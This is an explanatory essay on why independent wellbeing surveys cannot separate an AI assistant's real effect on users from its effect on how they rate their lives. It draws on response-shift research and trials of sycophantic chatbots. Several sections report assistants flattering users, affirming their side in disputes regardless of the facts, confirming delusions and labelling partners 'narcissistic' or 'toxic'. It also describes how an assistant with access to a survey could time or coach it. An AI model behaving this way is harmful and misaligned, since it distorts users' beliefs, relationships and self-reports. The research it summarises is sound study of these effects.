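# Why an independent wellbeing survey cannot correct for an AI assistant's influence on the person answering

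## What an independent survey protects and what it leaves open

A wellbeing survey asks people how their lives are going and records their answers as numbers. European statistical bodies have collected such numbers since the 1970s to follow whole populations, and researchers now also use them to study how AI assistants, general-purpose conversational programs such as ChatGPT, affect their users. For example, Kraut and Yang (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day and compared how lonely the two groups said they were. An obvious safeguard in such research is to make the survey independent, which means that the AI system cannot see, edit or time it and that the people who run it do not build the system. This protects the questionnaire but not the person answering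 it, because an assistant that someone talks to every day has ample opportunity to change what that person believes and expects before any questionnaire arrives.

In a hypothetical case, a woman has talked with an assistant most evenings for eight months, mostly about her job and her marriage. An outside institute that surveyed her before she began now asks her the same question again: "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" Last year she chose 7 on a scale from 0 to 10. Now she chooses 6. Her job, health and income haven't changed, and her husband listens to her about as well as he did before, but she has come to expect more listening because the assistant never tires and never changes the subject. The assistant had no access to the survey and no sign that it existed, and nobody trained it on her answer. Without those conversations, she would have chosen 7 again.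 Her score could as easily have risen if the assistant had persuaded her that most marriages are much like hers.

Such conversations are common. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* estimates that 27% of American adult internet users have significant social or emotional exchanges with AI systems. These users seek advice on important life issues, among other things.

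### What the questions ask of the respondent

The woman's question measures life satisfaction, a person's overall judgement of how their life is going. It comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that issues guidelines for national statistical offices. The OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025) uses a scale from 0 ("not at all satisfied") to 10 ("completely satisfied"), and the instructions are to give a considered judgement of life rather than report a passing mood.

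Researchers measure mood separately, using momentary affect, which is how good or bad a person feels when asked. They collect it by prompting people during the day. Large surveys can rarely do that, so they approximate it by asking how much of yesterday the respondent felt happy, worried, calm or sad, or by having people rate each activity in a diary from −3 (very unpleasant) to +3 (very pleasant).

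Another group of questions covers meaning, relationships and capability (what a person is able to do and be). In the OECD's versions, respondents rate how worthwhile they find the things they do, how satisfied they are with their personal relationships, and how much they agree that they can do what they "really want and value in life".

Life satisfaction, momentary affect and meaning cannot be checked against an outside measure. To rate life satisfaction, a respondent has to decide which parts of life count, weigh them, compare the result with some idea of how a life might go, and choose a number. The reporting standard is whatever the respondent silently uses for that comparison. A question about momentary affect demands less, but the respondent still has to notice a feeling, name it and rate its strength. For meaning, the guidelines let the respondent decide what counts as worthwhile. The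 OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025) rules out answers by proxy, even from a member of the same household. A laboratory can check its instruments against a standard of known accuracy, but *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) notes that in self-reports "the respondent is his/her own standard". In this case, the respondent has spent months talking with the assistant under study.

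### Three routes from assistant to answer

An AI assistant can affect a person's wellbeing score by influencing the survey, the person's life, or how the person judges and reports their wellbeing.

A developer or an assistant could change survey answers without changing anybody's life or outlook. A developer could ask the questions right after a pleasant conversation, or ask only people who have kept their subscriptions. An assistant with access to the survey could choose when to give it, or coach the user on what the question means. Even without manipulation, details like these change answers a lot. *Pooling Time Series Based on Slightly Different Questions About the Same Topic* (DeJonge, Veenhoven and colleagues, 2015) compares two Dutch life-satisfaction questions from 2008. Both went to representative samples of the same population, but after the usual stretching to a common scale, one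 gave a mean of 5.9 and the other 8.2. The National Academies' review *Additional Conceptual and Measurement Issues* reports a randomized American study in which asking about politics just before the life question lowered people's ratings of their own lives by about 0.6 of a point. Becoming unemployed has an effect of similar size. In British data, people interviewed by telephone rated their life satisfaction about half a point higher than people interviewed face to face.

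A competent outside institute can deal with most of this. It fixes the wording in advance and puts the wellbeing questions near the start, away from anything that stirs strong feelings. It spreads the interviews over the week, gives respondents privacy, and publishes how it reached them. These precautions work. When the American pollsters added a single transition question after the political ones, the 0.6-point drop almost disappeared. An outside institute also has no product to defend. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week randomized trial with 981 participants, and four of its eleven authors worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Readers therefore have to take some of the developer's conduct on trust, which they would not have to do with an independent survey, although the affiliation is not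 evidence of a fault in the results.

Who answers is harder to control. An independent survey stops a developer from choosing convenient respondents, but people still decide for themselves whether to reply. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk with invented personas, and only 439 of them (37.1%) responded again about a year later. The researchers applied a statistical correction for selective dropout. If the unhappiest users had been the most likely to drop out, the uncorrected averages would have made the product look better than it was, regardless of who ran the survey.

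The survey exists to detect the influence an assistant has by changing the person's life, and no safeguard should block that influence. If an assistant helps someone find work or sleep better, or takes up evenings they used to spend with friends, their answers should change. The person's outward circumstances need not change for their wellbeing to do so. The National Academies' review describes a man whose mood recovers after paraplegia as he replaces jogging, which he can no longer do, with goals such as wheelchair basketball. His body has not improved, but he spends more of his time feeling well, and the review counts that as a true change in wellbeing. If an assistant helped a user towards such goals, it would have done the user real good, and a survey that registered the improvement would be working properly.

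That leaves influence on how the person judges, which is how the assistant affected the woman's 6. The survey's independence does not prevent this, because the assistant influenced her rather than the survey. The institute can measure the effect of question order by reversing it, but she formed her expectations before she saw the questionnaire. She would bring the same expectations to a second institute's questionnaire, so two independent surveys could agree perfectly and both reflect the assistant's influence.

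### Response shift

Health and quality-of-life researchers encountered this problem long before AI assistants existed. They call it response shift, a change in what a respondent's answer means, so that answers from before and after the change are not directly comparable. It takes three forms.

Recalibration is a change in the standard behind a given number. In the usual example, a person with chronic pain rates it at 7 out of 10. She then has a kidney stone, which hurts far more, and afterwards she rates the chronic pain at 5. The chronic pain is exactly as strong as before, and only her idea of a 10 has changed. The same can happen with a question now in official use, because the OECD's recommended pain scale runs up to "the worst imaginable pain", which depends on what each respondent can imagine. The National Academies' review adds in a note that someone who has been through worse may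 bear the old pain with less distress. In that case, the 5 misreports her pain even though her wellbeing has improved.

Reprioritization is a change in how much each part of life counts towards overall quality of life. Vanier and colleagues give the example of a person with lasting motor damage from a car crash, whose relationships may then matter more to their quality of life than physical ability does. Reconceptualization is a change in what the respondent thinks the question is about. After a depressive illness, someone who used to think of exhaustion as physical may count it as part of mental health.

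Conversation could do each of these. The woman's raised expectation of being listened to is an example of recalibration. A user whose assistant keeps steering the talk back to career plans might start to give work more weight in their overall judgment. Another might pick up the assistant's habit of describing friendship as emotional support, and then take a question about relationships to be only about support.

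The medical examples mostly involve something terrible that makes ordinary life look better, but the scale can also stretch at its good end. *Shifts in subjective well-being scales*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the hypothetical example of someone who rates their life at 8 out of 10 and then has an experience that convinces them life can be far better than they had supposed. They now think of themselves as an 8 out of 50. If they took the new range literally, they would have to write about 2 on a form that still stops at 10, even though nothing in their life has become worse.

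A shift can also happen without a dramatic event. *Response shifting*, a synthesis of 14 qualitative studies of patients, found signs of recalibration in ten of the studies. Patients compared themselves with their own earlier condition or with people in poorer health, some of them imagined, and many lowered their expectations to avoid disappointment. Ordinary conversations with an assistant also involve comparisons and expectations. For example, when a user asks whether their marriage is normal, the answer gives them other marriages to compare it with.

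The closest precedent comes from education, in a 1979 study by Howard and others of a programme meant to make people less dogmatic. Vanier and colleagues trace the term "response shift" to this study. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic after the programme than before, yet in interviews they described it as beneficial. Howard attributed this to a change in what participants understood by dogmatism, which led them to judge themselves more strictly. Hiding the questionnaire from the trainers would not have changed that result.

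Specialists still disagree about the concept of response shift. Vanier and colleagues treat recalibration, reprioritization and reconceptualization as possible causes of response shift, and use the term itself only for the discrepancy when a change in scores is "not fully explained" by change in the thing the scores should measure. Some critics would drop the term because they think it mixes measurement faults with real changes in how people live. For judging an assistant, the relevant quantity is this discrepancy, the reporting effect, which is the part of a change in answers that comes from response shift rather than from a change in the wellbeing being measured. Whether every changed standard should count as an error is a separate question, and partly an ethical one.

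### Useful and insufficient

Suppose an independent survey finds that people who use an assistant answer differently than they would have without it. The survey's independence is good reason to think that neither the assistant nor its maker influenced the questions, the timing or the choice of respondents. But some of the difference may be a reporting effect rather than a difference in wellbeing, and the survey's own safeguards cannot be used to determine how much.

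An assistant can influence the person answering a survey without wanting to look good or knowing that anyone is measuring. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) wiped the chat history after every session of a three-week experiment. People assigned to an assistant that affirmed their views still ended up less satisfied with their social lives than people assigned to a neutral one, with no detectable difference in the time they spent with others. Hiding a survey from an assistant guards against tampering, but it does not stop the assistant from changing its users by talking to them.

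Nobody can infer the size of the reporting effect for assistants from the medical literature, but that literature gives an idea of scale. *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* (Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 150 studies that had looked for response shift. Most of the studies found some, but only 16.3% of the 4,868 individual effects they tested showed any. Where reviewers could work out the size, the median for recalibration mostly fell between 0.20 and 0.30 standard deviations, and the median for the other two forms rarely passed 0.15. The fall in social satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues measured was similarly modest, at 0.20, so a recalibration of ordinary size could produce or conceal an effect like that.

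Self-reports still have value. The OECD describes a research consensus that they are meaningful for the outcomes policymakers care about, even though people use the scales differently. Researchers also sometimes test for a response shift and find none. Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues (2008), in *Are they really that happy?*, tested whether recalibration explained the wellbeing reports of people with lung disease or diabetes, and concluded that it did not. Critics who dismiss an assistant's good survey results as response shift therefore need evidence that a shift occurred, and developers who cite those results need evidence that none did.

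## How an assistant changes answers on a survey it never sees

The woman with the evening conversations can't say how satisfied she is with her life without things that no questionnaire supplies: a standard for a good marriage, beliefs about how her husband treats her, an opinion of herself, concepts for what she feels, and a sense of how much weight her marriage has next to her job or her income. Talking with an assistant could change any of these. Researchers have run randomized trials with chatbots on standards, beliefs and self-assessment, but the evidence on concepts and weights comes mostly from interviews and from work outside AI. Much of the chatbot research concerns sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with and affirm the user whether or not the facts warrant it.

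### Comparison standards

The woman came to expect more of her husband because the assistant always listened. The best test of whether this happens to real users is a three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, which randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to four groups. One group talked with a sycophantic version of OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, one with a neutral version that gave several perspectives without taking sides, and one with a challenging version that questioned the user's views. The fourth group had no AI. Participants in the AI groups each held twelve conversations on personal matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which the user was considering something that might be unwise, so that automatic agreement could do harm.

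The difference in social satisfaction mentioned earlier was 0.20 standard deviations (d = 0.20), with the sycophantic group averaging 5.51 on a 7-point scale and the neutral group 5.70. The groups barely differed in time spent with other people (d = −0.03).

A mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect runs through an intermediate variable, suggests why social satisfaction fell in the sycophantic group. People in the neutral group felt more understood by the humans in their lives than by the assistant, by 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group, that gap was only 0.13. The narrower gap accounted for about 41% of the fall in social satisfaction, and once the researchers adjusted for it, the remaining effect was no longer statistically significant. Feeling understood by the assistant did not explain the fall on its own, and the sycophantic group did not report feeling significantly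 less understood by other people. This is what one would expect if the standard people used to judge their relationships had changed.

Other explanations remain possible. Sycophantic conversations about conflicts might have turned people against their friends, but when Ibrahim and colleagues tested this separately with 1,099 participants, a single conversation with the sycophantic assistant did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. It is harder to rule out that time with friends became less rewarding. In another of their experiments, with 592 people, those who had just discussed a problem with the sycophantic assistant felt more strongly that they had already talked it through enough (d = 0.26) and expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand (d = 0.18). If people in the long trial confided less in their friends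 for the same reason, they may have spent the same hours in shallower conversation, which would be a real loss that a survey ought to record. The trial measured how much time people spent together but not what they talked about, so the 0.19-point difference could reflect both a changed standard and a poorer social life.

The mediation result is weaker evidence than the difference between the groups, because the researchers randomized the assistant but not the gap in feeling understood. Something else about the conversations could have affected both that gap and social satisfaction. The researchers had also preregistered social satisfaction only as an exploratory measure. The comparison assistant was unusually neutral. Language models tend to agree by default, so the researchers ran each neutral reply through the model a second time to remove validating language. The group without AI completed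 only the opening and closing surveys, while the trial tracked social satisfaction weekly. The difference between the assistants may therefore have arisen because the sycophantic one lowered satisfaction or because the neutral one raised it.

Interviews give a better idea of how a standard might move. For *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had begun romantic relationships with AI companions as young adults. One woman compared the chatbot with a former boyfriend who "would not listen at all", and said the chatbot had changed what she looked for in a partner. A man who used xAI's chatbot, Grok, measured people against it as the perfect model and said he now noticed their faults at once. Another participant admitted to wanting a partner who was "a little more obedient". Any of them might now give a lower survey rating to a relationship that would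 once have contented them.

The same interviews contain a counterexample. A woman who kept up both an AI relationship and human ones agreed that her standards had risen slightly, but thought that continued contact with people gave her a clearer sense of what they could realistically do. All of this is self-report from a small group, recruited largely through online communities for users of AI companions, with no comparison group. It shows that some users say their standards have changed, but not how common this is.

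### Beliefs about one's own situation and other people

An answer also depends on what the respondent believes the facts are. Suppose the assistant persuades the woman that her husband is silent at dinner out of contempt, when he is actually tired. She may rate her marriage lower even though neither his behavior nor what she expects of a husband has changed.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied how easily a conversation changes beliefs of this kind. They first compared 11 language models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. Some of the test cases came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. When forum users had judged that the person asking was in the wrong, the models still sided with that person 51% of the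 time.

In a later experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it over eight turns with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Afterwards, those who had used the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point higher on a 7-point scale of how far they had been in the right, an increase of roughly 25%. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in experiments where people imagined themselves in a dispute described in writing and read a single reply. Neither making the tone warmer nor labelling the reply as human-written significantly changed these judgements.

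*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a preprint of the same work, describes a likely mechanism. The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or that person's point of view. Such omissions can leave a user with a false picture of a quarrel even if the replies contain no false statements. According to the preprint, the researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous, fairly minor conflicts, which left participants room to change their minds. Beliefs about a long marriage may be much harder to change in eight turns.

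These are the largest effects in this field, but they concern judgements about what participants had just been discussing. Cheng and colleagues did not measure how satisfied people were with the relationship, and the direction of any effect on satisfaction isn't obvious. A woman who decides that she was right about an argument might feel relieved, or more bitter towards her husband. In the imagined disputes, the comparison reply sided with the forum's verdict against the participant, so the difference between the groups combines the influence of an assistant that agreed with that of one that disagreed.

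*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest source of evidence on false beliefs in ordinary use. It analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, the consumer service of the AI company Anthropic, where several members of the team worked. A Claude model rated each relevant conversation for its potential to distort the user's picture of reality, and rated that potential as severe in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe cases included those in which the assistant confirmed a delusion or supplied fabricated information. However, the assistant seldom invented things. Far more often, it validated what the user already suspected, and the user then built on the validation. The most common subject was what someone else was thinking or feeling.

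Rates were much higher in personal conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, compared with under 1% in software development. Signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of all conversations. In about 50 such cases summarized by Sharma and colleagues, most users kept believing it and only a minority expressed regret. Some users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators.

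Users who still hold these beliefs can't report an influence they don't recognize, so asking "Has the assistant misled you?" would miss most of them. But cases this severe are too rare to move an average much. If one user in a thousand rated their life three points lower because of a delusion, the mean would fall by 0.003 points. The published rates are per conversation and can't be converted into a share of users, because a daily user has hundreds of conversations a year and the bad ones probably cluster among a few people. Sharma and colleagues regard their count of adopted beliefs as a lower bound, since many people never come back to tell the assistant what they did. Milder, more common distortions are likely to matter more for a population survey, but the transcripts contain no information about their effect on wellbeing scores.

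Beliefs can also shift gradually, even on a subject that the conversations were not mainly about. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 British adults talk with a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers directly altered the internal activity of the chatbot's model, Meta's open Llama-3.1-70B, to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", which meant joking, simulating emotion, disclosing things about itself and showing interest in the user. Participants talked about either personal and emotional matters or British policy debates. Afterwards, those with a relationship-seeking version were about 5 percentage points more inclined to believe that AI systems in general really are conscious. In a parallel study where people had only one conversation,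 this difference did not appear a month later.

### Self-assessment

Several wellbeing questions require people, more or less directly, to judge themselves, including the OECD's questions on whether they can do what they want in life and whether the things they do are worthwhile. An assistant that praises its users could raise their scores on these questions. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) sets out the theory that users take praise as confirmation of their competence and value, which raises their confidence at first, but that repeated praise may lead to unrealistic self-assessments and a need for more affirmation.

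Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether an assistant changes people's answers on a survey it never sees. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 3,285 people had short conversations with chatbots about political topics such as gun control. Chatbots that validated participants' opinions made those opinions more extreme and participants more certain of them. These chatbots also made participants more inclined to see themselves as better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. This spillover is surprising because a conversation about gun control contains little evidence about a person's empathy.

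Ibrahim and colleagues looked for the same inflation after three weeks of personal conversations and did not find it. One of their main outcomes was whether people rated themselves above the average person, and the sycophantic group did so no more than the neutral group (d = 0.06, p = 0.26). People showed a slight tendency to rate themselves above the specific people in their lives, but it was not statistically significant (d = 0.11, p = 0.08).

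Timing may explain the difference. Rathje and colleagues studied brief conversations, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues compared surveys from before and after three weeks, by which time a passing boost could have faded. The comparison groups also differed. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026), a news account of the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, reports that they included chatbots that questioned participants' views and, as a control, a conversation about cats and dogs. A chatbot that argues back may lower people's self-regard, which would make a flattering one look more powerful by comparison. The p-value of the null result also implies that the data are still compatible with a true effect of about 0.15. The present evidence makes it plausible that flattery briefly raises self-regard, but does not show that the rise lasts.

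When praise raises someone's opinion of themselves, their survey answers can change partly because their life has improved, not only because they report it differently. Chen and Hiniker interviewed a woman whose AI companion kept telling her she was funnier and cleverer than she thought. She started college with more confidence, approached people she would otherwise have avoided, and made friends. Even if the praise was exaggerated, a higher score for her relationships would be correct because she had made those friends.

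### The concepts people use for their feelings

A man who has always called himself "tired" may learn from an assistant to call the same state "burnout" or "anxiety". When a survey next asks how anxious he felt yesterday, he gives a higher number because he now labels some of his experience differently. His feelings are the same, and he is comparing himself with the same people as before.

Mental-health education offers a close analogy. In *Are mental health awareness efforts contributing to the rise in reported mental health problems?* (2023), the psychologists Lucy Foulkes and Jack Andrews proposed the prevalence inflation hypothesis. Awareness campaigns help some people recognize a disorder they have and report it more accurately, but may also lead others to interpret milder, ordinary distress as a mental-health problem. Foulkes and Andrews add that the label can intensify the distress.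 Someone who decides that their nerves before a party are an anxiety disorder may begin to avoid parties, and avoiding them makes the anxiety worse. The label has then changed how the person feels as well as how they describe it.

All of this could happen in conversation with an assistant, perhaps more readily than through a school lesson or a poster, because the assistant can apply the label to the user's own week. We don't know whether it does, as Ibrahim and colleagues, Cheng and colleagues, and Kirk and colleagues designed their trials for other questions. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who spent the month discussing emotional matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed policy (0.06 standard deviations), which loosely fits the hypothesis. But the researchers suggest that the policy conversations may have done people more good, and the data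 don't show whether people had a worse month or had only learned new words to describe it. A proper test would randomly assign people to assistants that describe the same troubles in either clinical or everyday terms, then check both what people report and what they do.

Users also seem to pick up concepts from chatbots. Another of Chen and Hiniker's participants grew up in a family where frustration usually came out as shouting. Her AI companion regularly asked how she felt and helped her tell anger from sadness, and she believed this had made her more patient. She might report more negative emotions on a survey because she now notices more of them, or fewer because she handles them better, or the two effects might cancel out. Other concepts are less benign. In some of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues examined, the assistant confidently described users' partners as "narcissistic",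 "toxic" or "gaslighting". A user who adopts such a word for ordinary disagreements can then apply it to the whole relationship, including the years before they used the assistant.

People's idea of what counts as a relationship may be changing. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, most people continued to see the chatbot as more of a tool than a friend, but the relationship-seeking versions moved them towards "friend" by more than 14 percentage points, one of the largest effects in the study. The OECD's question about satisfaction with personal relationships does not mention machines. If some respondents start to count the assistant among their relationships, they may report higher satisfaction even if they are getting on no better with people, and their answers will no longer be comparable with their earlier ones. This possibility follows from the finding, but Kirk and colleagues did not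 test it.

### The weight given to parts of life

An assistant can change a person's overall rating of their life by changing how much each part matters to them, even if their beliefs about each part and the standards they judge it by stay the same. Suppose a man would rate his income at 4 and his relationships at 8 on a scale from 0 to 10. If he gives them equal weight, his overall rating is 6. If an assistant convinces him that relationships matter three times as much as money, his overall rating becomes 7. People probably don't calculate their ratings this neatly, but the example shows that a change in priorities can change the overall rating by a whole point.

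The most relevant evidence that information can change people's priorities comes from an experiment that did not involve a chatbot. In *Is Money Overrated?*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Perez-Truglia and Rubião (2026) asked Americans how much a 20% rise in income would add to their life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 100. The average guess was 6.8 points for themselves and 5.2 for the average person. Half, chosen at random, then read three screens of research evidence, which put the gain at about one point and explained that people get used to higher incomes and come to want more.

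When asked again, people who had read the evidence expected an average gain of 4.2 points for themselves, compared with 7.0 in the control group. About a third of this effect remained a month later. Readers also became slightly less willing to choose a job with 20% more pay and 20% longer hours (by 0.09 standard deviations). The estimates for other choices between money and free time, sleep or a shorter commute were in the same direction, but not all were statistically significant.

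The experiment did not test whether the evidence changes answers to a wellbeing survey. Perez-Truglia and Rubião asked respondents about their own life satisfaction before showing them the evidence, and the effects they report are on beliefs and choices. Someone who gives income less weight when choosing a job may well give it less weight when judging their life, but they may not. It is also unclear whether an assistant would be more or less persuasive than the three screens. The screens cited sources and made a careful case, which most conversations about money do not, but an assistant can return to the subject every week and talk about the user's own job.

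Sharma and colleagues looked for a related effect in the Claude conversations: users adopting value judgements that were not their own. Many people asked the assistant for moral verdicts, often on a partner or on their own behaviour, and apparently accepted its answers. The study found no confirmed case of someone's judgement ending up at odds with their own values. But its method could detect such a case only if the user said so in the same conversation, and a person whose priorities have shifted gradually has no particular reason to mention it.

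### Mood after a conversation and health after a month

Kirk and colleagues measured momentary mood and broader psychological health in people who talked with a chatbot for weeks. Relationship-seeking versions of the chatbot left people in a slightly better mood after a conversation than colder versions did, by about 2.5 percentage points on average. This benefit shrank over the twenty sessions. People also found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones at the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth.

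At the end of the month, the researchers measured depression, anxiety, general wellbeing, loneliness and social connection with standard questionnaires. The chatbot's warmth had made no detectable difference. The estimated effect was zero standard deviations for emotional health (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 for social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out anything but a very small average effect on these scores, but they apply only to the difference between warmer and colder chatbots. The only comparison with people who had hardly used the chatbot was with participants in the single-conversation study, and the researchers had not assigned people at random between the two studies.

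But the participants had changed in other ways. Those who used relationship-seeking chatbots felt sadder when conversations ended and were more eager to seek AI companionship in future. Two groups could therefore have the same average wellbeing score despite having come to think quite differently about companionship. If a chatbot improved people's wellbeing but also raised the standard by which they judged it, the two effects could cancel out and leave the scores unchanged. Nothing in the data suggests that this happened, but a null result on a wellbeing scale does not rule it out.

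### How large the effects are

Outside the experiments on disputes, most of the measured effects are small. The difference in social satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues found on a 7-point scale equals about a third of a point on a scale from 0 to 10. The woman's fall from 7 to 6 is about three times as large, and it is in her rating of her life as a whole, which a change in one area would presumably affect less. Several results that would have supported a stronger influence were null. In the same trial, three weeks with the sycophantic version did not significantly change people's willingness to admit they might be wrong, and its effect on their emotional wellbeing was no different from that of the neutral or challenging versions.

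Ibrahim and colleagues found that their main results were not concentrated among participants with weak social ties, agreeable personalities or high trust in AI advice. For those outcomes, at least, the small average effect more likely reflects a slight shift among many users than a large effect on a few vulnerable people. A shift of a fifth of a standard deviation would hardly matter when advising one person, but it could matter a good deal when comparing two competing assistants, which may differ by no more than that.

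These effect sizes were also measured on particular models, all older than the assistants people use in October 2026. The trials that lasted for weeks used the November 2024 version of GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B, which Kirk and colleagues describe as far smaller than the leading systems of the time. Some of the shorter studies used newer models. Hedrih reports that Rathje and colleagues also tested GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, and most of the conversations in the Claude analysis were with models from 2025.

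It is hard to guess whether current assistants have more influence. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. In their trial, moderately warm chatbots produced the most attachment, more than very warm ones, and the typical 2025 model was approaching that level of warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues expect memory of past conversations to strengthen the effects, but when Kirk and colleagues gave some participants a chatbot with memory, it made little difference to most outcomes. Developers can also train assistants to be less sycophantic, but 54.6% of the people whom Ibrahim and colleagues offered a choice of three styles preferred the sycophantic one, so training on user approval could work against this.

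The effect of longer use is also unknown. The woman had been talking with her assistant for eight months, while the long trials lasted three or four weeks. In the income experiment, two thirds of the change in beliefs had faded within a month, but nobody had repeated the message. An assistant that someone talks to every evening can repeat a message indefinitely, and a trial of a few weeks cannot establish whether a standard that has begun to move will keep moving, level off or return to where it was.

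## What a control group can and cannot recover

The standard way to address the problem of the woman's 6 is to use a control group instead of comparing her with herself a year earlier. Researchers could recruit several thousand people, randomly choose who gets the assistant, and have an independent institute survey everyone some months later. If the people with the assistant average 7.3 and the others 7.0, and the gap is too large to be luck, then the assistant raised the answers by 0.3 points.

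People who talk to an assistant every evening may be lonelier or more worried than people who don't, so comparing users with non-users mixes those differences with the assistant's effect. Comparing the same people before and after they start using the assistant picks up whatever else happened that year, such as a recession. Random assignment deals with both problems, apart from chance imbalances that shrink as the sample grows.

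A randomly assigned control group also evens out differences in how people use the scale. Goff (2022), in *Causal identification with subjective outcomes*, gives the example of lottery players. Future winners and losers include the same mix of generous and severe raters, and the mix stays the same after the draw provided that winning hasn't changed what anyone means by an 8. Without that condition, Goff notes, a researcher who cannot observe happiness directly cannot separate an effect on happiness from an effect on reporting unless they make some other assumption. Goff would judge the condition case by case, and doubts that it holds for schooling, which may well change a person's idea of an 8. Months of conversation with an AI assistant about one's own life seem closer to schooling than to a lottery prize, so the condition may not hold there either.

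### Two assistants with the same score

The 0.3 points are therefore a sum:

*difference in answers = effect on wellbeing + reporting effect*

The effect on wellbeing is the amount by which answers would have changed if everyone had gone on using the scale as they would have without the assistant. The reporting effect is the rest. In symbols, let H₀ and H₁ be a person's wellbeing without and with the assistant, and let r₀ and r₁ be the ways they would turn wellbeing into a number in each case. Then

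r₁(H₁) − r₀(H₀) = [r₀(H₁) − r₀(H₀)] + [r₁(H₁) − r₀(H₁)].

The group with the assistant supplies the average of r₁(H₁), and the control group supplies the average of r₀(H₀). To split the sum, the researchers would also need r₀(H₁) (the wellbeing of someone who has the assistant, rated by the standard of someone who doesn't), but nobody in either group gives that rating.

Suppose assistant A helps its users sleep and settle their quarrels, which raises their wellbeing by 0.3 points, and doesn't change the standards by which they rate their lives. Assistant B takes up evenings that its users would have enjoyed more with friends, which lowers their wellbeing by 0.1 points. It also persuades them that most people's lives are duller than theirs, so they rate any given life 0.4 points higher than they used to. Both assistants score +0.3 on the survey, although B has made its users worse off.

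A larger trial would not distinguish B from A. If answers have a standard deviation of 2 points, a trial with 1,000 people in each group gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.12 to 0.48. With 100,000 in each group, the interval narrows to between 0.28 and 0.32. But both trials estimate only the sum, which is the same for A and B. A more independent surveyor would not help either, since B's users would give any institute the same answers.

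Anyone who presents the 0.3 as a gain in wellbeing has assumed that the reporting effect is zero. Random assignment alone does not justify that assumption. Researchers have tests that try to separate the effect on wellbeing from the effect on reporting, and they can calculate how large a reporting effect would have to be to overturn a result.

### Thresholds between the answers

Adding up points is a simplification, because respondents choose whole numbers. Economists usually assume that wellbeing varies continuously and that each respondent has their own thresholds between one answer and the next, ten of them on a scale from 0 to 10.

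Suppose the woman's wellbeing last year was 66 on a hidden scale from 0 to 100, and her threshold between answering 6 and answering 7 was 64, so she answered 7. This year her wellbeing is still 66, but the threshold has risen to 69, so she answers 6. She would also have answered 6 if the threshold had stayed at 64 and her wellbeing had fallen to 61. In general, lowering all of a person's thresholds has the same effect on their answers as raising their wellbeing by the same amount, so no number of answers to the same question can distinguish the two.

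If thresholds stay fixed, a randomized trial can recover the direction of the assistant's effect, as long as that direction is the same for everyone. Goff lets thresholds differ between people and assumes only that a rise in happiness never lowers a person's answer. The difference between the groups' average answers is then a weighted combination of the effects on individuals, with no negative weights. The size of that difference is hard to interpret, because someone who moves from 63 to 65 across a threshold at 64 adds a whole point to the total, while someone who moves from 65 to 68 without crossing a threshold adds nothing. If thresholds can move, the direction can be wrong too, since Assistant B could make all its users slightly worse off and still raise the average answer.

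### Whether ranked answers fix the direction of a difference

Even when nobody's thresholds move, the average answer can rise while average wellbeing falls. An 8 ranks above a 7, but we can't tell from the answers whether the step from 7 to 8 is as large as the step from 3 to 4. Two people might both answer 5 without an assistant, but with one, the first answers 8 and the second 3. Their average answer rises from 5 to 5.5, but if the loss from 5 to 3 is larger than the gain from 5 to 8, their average wellbeing has fallen.

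Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, argue that this problem affects most research on happiness. They show that, without assumptions about how happiness is distributed, survey answers can establish which of two groups is happier on average only under conditions that real data will probably never meet. If a question has three possible answers, for example, nobody in the happier group can choose the lowest and nobody in the other group can choose the highest. Part of the problem, as Bond pointed out in an account from Purdue University (2019), is that people who choose the same answer may differ in how strongly they feel, and the studies cannot measure by how much.

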